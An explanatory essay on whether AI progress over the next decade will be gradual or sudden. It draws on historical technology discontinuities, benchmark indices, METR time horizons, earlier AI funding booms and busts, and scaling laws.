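# Gradual or sudden AI progress over the next decade, and how hype and funding compare with what AI can do

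## What would count as gradual or sudden progress?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means improvement in what computer systems can do at tasks that require thought, such as writing software, proving theorems or answering questions in plain language. Most recent progress has come from large language models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Both stages use a lot of computing power, and companies spend heavily on the chips and data centres that supply it.

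People disagree about whether AI progress over the next ten years will be gradual or sudden. Some expect gradual improvement, perhaps fast, that follows a trend an observer could have projected in advance. Others expect a jump that would have been hard to predict from earlier data, caused by a new method or by AI that speeds up its own development. Rising investment makes the dispute harder to settle, because it may reflect what AI can do or only what investors hope it will do. Much of the disagreement also comes from people using the same words to mean different things.

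### Trend, acceleration and discontinuity

Imagine a test on which someone records the best AI score each year, and three invented histories of that score.

| Invented history | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Acceleration | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Discontinuity | 10 | 12 | 14 | 40 | 42 | 44 |

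A forecaster who extends a straight line from year 2 predicts the steady trend correctly. In the acceleration, the yearly gain rises from two points to four and stays there. No single year looks strange, but the forecast is off by two points, then four, then six. In the discontinuity, the score jumps 26 points in year 3, then resumes its old pace.

The research group AI Impacts measures such leaps in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) divides the new gain by that yearly rate and subtracts the years that passed. In the invented example, 26 points at two a year is 13 years of progress, and one year passed, so the discontinuity is 12 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. Those labels suit ships and bridges, which have records going back centuries, but are far too coarse for AI. On a measure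 that doubles every seven months, a ten-year discontinuity would mean about 17 doublings, a factor of more than 100,000. Even a jump of one or two years would be a major event.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the analyst fits to the earlier points. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. AI Impacts gets 11 or 13 years for the same ship if the curve is a hyperbola, which steepens towards a vertical line. Analysts must also decide what to expect after a jump. Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers keep the old trend after one jump and switch to a new, faster one after two in a row. This is because they can't tell at first whether a jump is a one-off or the start of faster progress.

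One way to choose between curves is to test how well they forecast. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI development, fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of several records and checked each against the following months. This is a harder test than fitting existing data, which a flexible enough curve can always do. The candidates included a single straight line, a hyperbola, and a pair of lines that allowed both a jump and a change of slope. The pair of lines did best on three of the four measures.

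### How the measure shapes the verdict

Progress can be gradual and still be very fast. Suppose the longest job an AI system can handle starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. After seven years and 12 doublings, it reaches 4,096 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies by the same amount, this growth is a straight line. On an ordinary axis, it looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply, because the last doubling adds 2,048 hours, slightly more than all the earlier doublings combined. Analysts like the logarithmic chart because it makes a break in the trend easy to see, but employers and regulators have to deal with the increase in hours.

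Thresholds are another source of surprise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, uses a simulated network attack with 32 steps. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in at least one of ten attempts. Gradual improvement at each step can abruptly take the completed attack, which is what defenders worry about, from practically impossible to likely. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. At 95% per step it completes 19% of attempts, and at 99% about 73%.

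OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described something similar in November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks the company's models by log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, answers to open mathematical problems began to arrive one after another. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. A forecaster could have predicted the loss correctly without predicting the mathematical results.

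### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most evidence on AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0% to 100%. Each can measure improvement for only a few years, from when models start to score above 0% until they approach 100%. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was near the end of that range on a set of school-level word problems, with 92%, and near the start on a set modelled on a mathematics competition, with 1%.

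The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by stitching benchmarks together, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model has a capability C. Every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the three combine in a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

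The curve is S-shaped, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Results from models that were scored on two benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other, and these links let Epoch compare models that were never scored on the same benchmark.

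A benchmark's slope, or how steeply scores rise with capability, affects how sudden progress looks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A large jump on one benchmark can therefore come from a routine gain in capability.

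Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon (described below), according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so a straight-line rise in the ECI over the years would be a finding about the models rather than an assumption of the method.

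The ECI has to assume that one number can describe a model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this is untrue but keep the assumption for simplicity. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being strong in its own field, and developers can train towards popular benchmarks. The score also depends on which benchmarks are used, which is why Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for software and mathematics.

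Still, the index captures a good deal that pretraining loss misses. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, look nearly alike on OpenAI's loss chart. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models with almost the same loss. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of around 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI.

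### The time horizon

ECI points have no natural unit. The time horizon does: hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed it at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. They gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking the right file from four names, takes a person three seconds; speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers estimated the length of the rest. Each AI model then made about eight attempts at every task. The chance of success again follows a logistic curve:

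chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of only about 24 minutes, but it should still complete about 23% of eight-hour tasks. This fivefold gap between the two horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. The main difference from the ECI is that this method bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes a person, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from the scores of AI models.

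METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon also cannot do every job that takes a person two hours. The human times assume a capable newcomer to the project, and on METR's own code such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic marking, which much office work lacks. Horizons can be much shorter outside software, and a January note by METR (2026) puts those for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower.

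The figures are also rough. In the same note, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Long tasks are scarce, and METR warns that its current set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In a March note, METR (2026) recalculated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's results, because removing a few odd failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. A gap of 30% between two models may therefore mean very little. The trend over several years is more reliable, since an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts most models in the same direction. METR (2026) reported that the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days when it enlarged its task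 set.

### Hype, funding, capability and use

The ECI and the time horizon measure capability, which is what a model can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Realised capability is what AI achieves in actual work, such as finished tasks, revenue or productivity. Hype is what people say AI can do or will soon be able to do, and funding is the money people commit to AI.

Realised capability is the hardest of these to measure. In a passage quoted by Ftrain, Anthropic sets METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 beside records from its coding tool, Claude Code, where even at the 99.9th percentile the model worked for only about 42 minutes before its turn ended. Anthropic cautions that the two figures are mostly not comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Claude Code's is the time the model ran, and users could interrupt it. Results also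 depend on how AI's contribution is defined. Claude takes part in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development work but leads only 26% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

Claims can exceed capability, capability can exceed use, and spending can exceed revenue. One of these gaps can close while another widens. Suppose a company announces that its AI will prepare business tax returns, and a year later a new model does so in tests. The gap between claim and capability has closed, but the gap between capability and use has widened because accountants still have to sort out liability and connect the model to their records.

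The gap between spending and revenue can widen by one measure and narrow by another. In an invented example, yearly spending rises from 10 to 20 billion dollars while revenue rises from 4 to 12 billion. The shortfall grows from 6 to 8 billion dollars, but the share of spending covered by revenue also rises, from 40% to 60%. An investor worried about cash and one looking for signs of demand could draw opposite conclusions from these figures.

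In late 2024 and early 2025, public discussion of AI progress diverged from what AI could do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines in autumn 2024 declaring that making models bigger no longer brought worthwhile gains, and the disappointment over GPT-4.5 the following February. Between that autumn and the spring, OpenAI released o1 and o3, which made the large gains in Kaplan's figures. Pessimism about one method had spread to AI progress in general. Funding can also affect capability directly. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argued that investors might pull back if profits failed to appear, and that progress could then plateau for purely financial reasons.

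### Why the answer matters

If progress follows a steady trend, governments and companies can track it and adjust as they go. An acceleration leaves them less time between warnings, and a discontinuity may give no warning, so they would have to prepare for it in advance. Pauses are also risky. Leicht expects a lull to make policymakers complacent while chips keep getting cheaper, so progress afterwards could be explosive.

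The pace of progress determines how long people have to find and fix safety problems. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the speed of progress determines how fast the risks from advanced models increase. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor their models better. The choice of measure would then affect which models are held back. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index, so a limit on loss alone would have held it back before o3, the more capable model.

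## What do earlier technologies and earlier AI booms show?

Good measurements of AI go back only a few years, which is too short a record to show how often progress jumps, but other technologies have longer records. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected histories of 37 measures of technological progress (38 in the final tally), such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that ten events put at least one measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. The list excludes cases where the earlier trend was too irregular to extrapolate.

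| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
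| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a passenger crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

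### What the jumps had in common

Around 1909 the fastest ocean liners averaged about 26 knots. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in a converted bomber at 106 knots, a gain of 80 knots. AI Impacts calculated that this was 351 years ahead of the earlier trend, which implies that ships had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year. At that pace, gaining 80 knots would have taken 361 years, and ten of those had passed since the liners' record.

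The jump is much smaller if ship speeds are assumed to grow by a constant percentage each year. The steamship *Oregon* held the record in 1884 at 18.6 knots, so speeds grew by about 1.4% a year between then and 1909. At that rate, ships would have reached 106 knots after roughly 104 years. The flight would then be about 95 years ahead of the trend and would no longer be on the list.

On either reading, observers could have predicted the jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. When one could, the record reflected sixteen years of gains in speed at once. Grace thinks observers could have predicted the jump that missiles caused in the same way. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a ballistic missile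 has to travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean at all. The simulated network attack described earlier works similarly.

Four of the ten events involve crossing the Atlantic, which suggests that measures with a built-in threshold are prone to jumps. Jumps were also more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to the purpose of the whole effort. The 16 product features in the study averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less clear ones, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7.

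A record-breaking feature may be worth little in practice. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The telegraph cable of 1858 worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were far more useful to their owners, but they may not have made explosive power any cheaper at first. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the costs in 2014 dollars. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development.

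Growth changed speed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often the first sign of an acceleration, and a forecaster who sees one should expect more fast progress.

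### How common are jumps?

About 32% of the trends contain at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. That is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching online for graphs with sudden steps, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the resulting set is heavily skewed.

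Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to get round this by starting from a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere took 50 technologies, ranging from aviation to roller coasters, from Wikipedia's histories of technology and judged each one after reading about it briefly. In a table posted in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Sempere marked 12 of the 50 (24%) as having a plausible big discontinuity at some point.

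Sempere's list is fairer, but its verdicts are less reliable because they are one person's impressions, and some look wrong. The table includes the transistor because of the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible, but another commenter pointed out that the cost of computing was falling at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. The AI Impacts team had data on seven of the twelve technologies that Sempere marked as big and found a discontinuity in only three. If the same share of all twelve held up, about five technologies in 50 would remain, or 10%. Sempere also arrives at roughly 10%, after assuming that a third of the twelve would hold up.

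A jump could come at any time in a technology's history, so the chance in a particular decade is lower than the chance over the whole history. Sempere suggests 1% a year for technologies that have a jump at all, which gives about 1% per decade for a technology picked at random. For AI, Sempere raises the figures by feel to a 30% chance of ever having a large jump and 2% a year if it does, which implies 5% or 6% over ten years. Another participant in the conversation accepts 24% for a technology's whole history, but goes well below 5% for a jump just as AI reaches roughly human level, because that is a much more specific event and many people have already spent decades finding the easy improvements in AI.

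These estimates show that large jumps happen, so nobody can rule one out on principle, but such jumps are rare enough that a forecaster who expects one soon needs a specific reason. The estimates are of very little use for judging jumps of a few years, which would already be major events in AI. The study has two AI measures, image recognition and chess. In 2012 AlexNet, the neural network that convinced many researchers that the method was promising, was a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. In 2008 the best chess program was about four years ahead. Neither reached ten years, so the study records no discontinuity in AI.

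It is unclear whether AI will progress more like steamships or the atomic bomb. While steamship companies competed for the Atlantic speed title, the record rose in small steps. AI Impacts takes this as weak evidence that measures improve more smoothly when many people are trying to improve them, as they are in AI. The Manhattan Project supports the case for sudden progress, since it combined newly discovered physics with a huge and sudden rise in spending. AI has also had surges in funding before, though they were much smaller.

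### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer translating Russian into English. It translated more than sixty sentences with a 250-word dictionary and six grammar rules. In IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the linguist Léon Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might be translating in important fields. He thought scientific writing in general might need as many as a hundred rules.

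Twelve years later, the US government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC, 1966) estimated that federal spending on machine translation and related subjects had totaled about $20 million over ten years. The Air Force was paying $36 per thousand Russian words for machine translations that people then corrected, while outside translators charged $33. In the committee's own trial, correcting the machine's text took as long as translating from scratch. The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation and said the sentences from 1954 read better than anything the newer systems produced.

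Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a history of the report, objects to that last comparison. The 1954 program was built for the sixty sentences it translated, while the later systems had to translate scientific papers that nobody had prepared for them. This difference also shows why the demonstration misled people, since it left out almost everything that makes translation hard. Hutchins also estimates that American translation research received closer to $12–13 million.

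Sponsors had begun to leave before the report appeared. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Georgetown received nothing after 1963. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a small number of American projects still going. The committee wanted some research on language to continue. A letter at the front of the National Academies edition of the report recommends $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That is more than the previous decade's average of $2 million a year, based on the committee's own total.

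On quality and cost, this was a technical failure. But the committee had asked only whether machines could help the US government read Russian, at a time when it had more translators than it needed. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. Other customers had different needs, and Georgetown's system stayed in use at a nuclear laboratory in Tennessee and another in Italy. The German company Siemens revived the University of Texas project in 1978. Hutchins's *Machine Translation* describes a wider recovery in the 1980s, with new methods and systems in regular use. This had taken about thirty years, rather than the three to five Dostert predicted.

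### The Lighthill report

Predictions about AI as a whole were bolder. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can. By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, wanted to know whether the field deserved its support. Edinburgh's AI researchers were pressing for an expensive American computer, the DEC10, which most of their US colleagues used. The council asked James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, for an outside opinion.

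According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill (1973) credited factory automation with tangible gains and thought computers had helped psychology and neurology, but dismissed most research that pursued AI for its own sake. British support for AI shrank to a few universities.

Lighthill's report is hard to treat as a neutral test of the technology. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill towards its concerns before the work began, and that he had long believed the best research stays close to practical problems. McCarthy, one of the field's founders, notes in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and cited no specific papers. Even so, Lighthill's broad complaint was fair, because programs that did well in small artificial worlds mostly failed when the number of possibilities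 grew.

Funding could also end after a success. From 1971 the US defence research agency, now called DARPA, spent about $15 million on developing software that could understand speech. In 1976 Harpy, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University, recognised sentences from a vocabulary of 1,011 words and met the programme's main targets, but it ran slowly on costly machines and accepted only a restricted grammar. The agency declined to fund the programme for another five years.

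### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Some worked. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose the parts for customers' orders, and estimated in the mid-1980s that it was saving $40 million a year.

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason, converse and translate. It cost about $400 million. Fear of falling behind led other governments to spend more too. Britain's Alvey programme combined £350 million of public and private money, and DARPA spent around $1 billion over a decade on its Strategic Computing Initiative.

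The commercial AI market began to shrink in 1987, as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up with the special computers many companies had bought to run AI software. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain, because somebody had to revise the rules whenever the products or the business changed, and they failed badly on cases the rules didn't cover. DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time. Japan's project ended in 1992. It had produced working parallel computers for logical reasoning, but they found few buyers and were nothing close to the conversational machine in the original plan.

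XCON worked within limits and justified its cost. Programs like it were also supposed to become general reasoners, but none did, no matter how many rules people wrote for them. More funding would probably have added more rules without changing that.

### Driverless cars

The latest completed cycle of boom and retreat was in driverless cars. In 2016 Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. The following year General Motors said its subsidiary Cruise would start carrying passengers in large cities in 2019. Ford and Volkswagen put billions of dollars into a joint company, Argo AI, and GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

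Both dates passed. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. A year later, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permit. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had already opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, two years before Argo closed. It was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 a week across six American metropolitan areas, a doubling roughly every seven months. Waymo's own researchers found that, over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go gave 3.1 million driverless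 rides in the third quarter of 2025.

Waymo's cars still kept to areas the company had prepared, and remote staff gave guidance in situations the software couldn't handle. Nobody could yet buy a car that would drive itself anywhere. Ford had correctly forecast that a commercial service would exist by 2021, but the service was tiny and another company ran it. Ford's chief executive said Argo was closed because profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. Better driving earns a driverless taxi nothing extra until it is reliable enough to do without a safety driver, so years of improvement brought in little revenue before the number of rides rose quickly.

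### Did progress stop when the money left?

In all these cases, sponsors had paid for a result by a certain date and didn't have it by then. The technologies were at very different stages when that happened. Machine translation was worse than human translation, and the Fifth Generation's main idea had not brought it close to its goal. Harpy had met its targets, and robotaxis needed a few more years. A funding cut is therefore decent evidence that someone promised a technology too soon, but poor evidence about whether the technology can work.

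Chess is a rare case in which progress was measured continuously through one of the AI winters. AI Impacts has yearly ratings of the best program from 1984 to 2018, a period that includes the collapse of the expert-systems market. The ratings rose so smoothly that Grace finds the four-year lead of 2008 eye-catching. Whatever happened to AI budgets, chess programs benefited from the faster processors that chipmakers kept producing for other customers. Rule-based translation and expert systems gained less from faster machines, since people still had to write the rules.

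Capability also advanced at organisations that kept funding the work. Neural networks were unpopular in the early 1990s, but researchers at Bell Labs trained them to read handwritten digits, and banks were using the resulting systems to process cheques later in the decade. Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept supporting Waymo's driverless cars while others gave up. Funding cuts narrowed the range of methods people tried and probably delayed some of them by years. None of these cases shows what would have happened if every sponsor had left at once.

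### Does AI follow a hype cycle?

The best-known model of these reversals is the hype cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner has used since 1995. In it, expectations for a new technology climb to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" as early projects disappoint, and then recover to a plateau of ordinary use. People often cite the curve to argue that AI must be heading for a crash, or that a crash would only be a stage on the way to success. Both arguments hold only if most technologies follow the curve.

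Most new technologies don't follow the path of Gartner's hype cycle, from excitement through disappointment to wide use. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016, which featured more than 200 technologies. He found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then roughly followed the whole path, including cloud computing and 3D printing. More than 50 appeared in only one year. In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow the full path. Many spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that did slump never recovered.

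Both counts rely on Gartner's placements, which are its analysts' judgements of the mood around a technology and don't measure what it can do. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) instead traced public expectations for internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the peaks and troughs differed considerably in height and length. Because the timing varies so much, the curve can describe a boom afterwards but is little help in predicting when the next turn will come.

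Driverless cars have fit the curve well so far, with a peak in Gartner's 2015 chart, then a slump and a recovery in use. Machine translation also fits if the trough can last several decades, though in 1975 it would have seemed to be one of the technologies that never recovered. Gartner moved generative AI, which produces text and images, into the trough in the summer of 2025, just over a year before OpenAI's run of mathematical results.

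## How much capability does extra spending buy?

Extra spending improves language models more predictably than it improved expert systems. Researchers can estimate beforehand how much a model's predictions will improve if a developer trains it with more computing power. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, published the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The improvement continued over a huge range of computing power, but each further gain of the same size cost far more than the last.

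### Scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. As it grows, pretraining loss falls roughly along this curve:

loss = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and L₀ is a floor on the loss, because even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

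With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the 2020 paper's own chart shows this, with loss dropping from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Both axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit the line, which makes the improvement look much larger than it is.

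The exponent of 0.05 may be too pessimistic for reducible loss, because Kaplan and McCandlish's team fitted a curve with no floor. In their 2022 Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one with a floor. Their results imply an exponent of about 0.15, so ten times the compute would cut reducible loss by 30%, and halving reducible loss would take about 90 times the compute. Near the floor, total loss hardly moves even while the reducible part keeps shrinking at the same rate, so total loss levels off faster than a power law would predict. Ord considers this even worse news, but it doesn't show that progress on reducible loss is slowing.

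Small changes in loss can also come with large changes in what a model can do. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, each step would cut the loss by only 19%. Yet by OpenAI's description, GPT-2 could barely write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps.

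Ho and colleagues measured the link between compute and test scores directly. They took three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that shared the same methods and data but used different amounts of compute, and fitted a line to each generation:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k is the gain from compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The average k was 0.168 on the paper's own scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Those models score 130 and 150 on the ECI, so the average k equals roughly nine ECI points for every tenfold rise in compute, or just under three per doubling.

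This is why exponential spending can produce linear gains. If a developer raised its training budget from $10 million to $100 million, then to $1 billion and $10 billion, and changed nothing else, each step would add about nine points to its score. The first nine points would cost an extra $90 million, the next nine an extra $900 million, and the last nine an extra $9 billion. If each step took three years, the score would rise by about three points a year.

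### Effective compute

In practice developers get more from each dollar over time, because chips become cheaper and training methods improve. Effective compute combines these gains with the growth in budgets:

effective compute = training budget × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending multiplied by operations per dollar gives training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a developer needs for the same capability than in a base year. If, over a year, a developer triples its budget, chips perform a third more operations per dollar, and better methods cut the compute needed to a third, then training compute quadruples. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, rises twelvefold. Reaching the same capability a year earlier would have cost twelve times the original budget instead of three.

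Those totals match the estimates Ord used in January 2025, a fourfold yearly rise in training compute and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. The two factors multiply to a twelvefold rise, so their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where algorithms account for a little over 40%. At nine ECI points per tenfold rise, a twelvefold rise adds about ten points a year.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effective compute behind OpenAI's recent fall in loss. Between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open mathematical problems, loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.76, or 16%. With an exponent of 0.05, that would take about 37 times as much effective compute. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Zvi, who reports Ord's concern, doubts that it is, but OpenAI concedes that its test text is a small sample.

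### How fast do algorithms improve?

Using their value for k, Ho and colleagues subtracted the contribution of compute from each leading model's score and attributed the rest to better methods and data. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. With training compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute would rise 24-fold a year, worth about 13 ECI points, and better methods and data would account for 56% of the growth.

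The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on which Llama generation is used to estimate k. The first generation gives a fivefold yearly gain, the second fourfold, and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Llama 3.1 has the smallest k, meaning that extra compute improved it less, so more of the industry's progress is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result but found no good reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms could therefore account for anywhere from none to about three quarters of the growth in effective compute.

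Ho and colleagues also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They lacked the data to test this, and it may well be false. For example, an old method might have an exponent of 0.05 and a new one 0.06, with equal performance at some small amount of compute. If the new method used a million times that amount, the old one would need 16 times as much compute as the new one to match it. At a billion times, it would need 63 times as much. The efficiency gain from the same discovery would therefore depend on how much compute the developer used.

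Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a real case of this. An earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. They tested the main innovations on small models, added estimates from other research, and could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. They found most of the missing gain by comparing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, and including this raised the gain they could explain to almost 7,000-fold.

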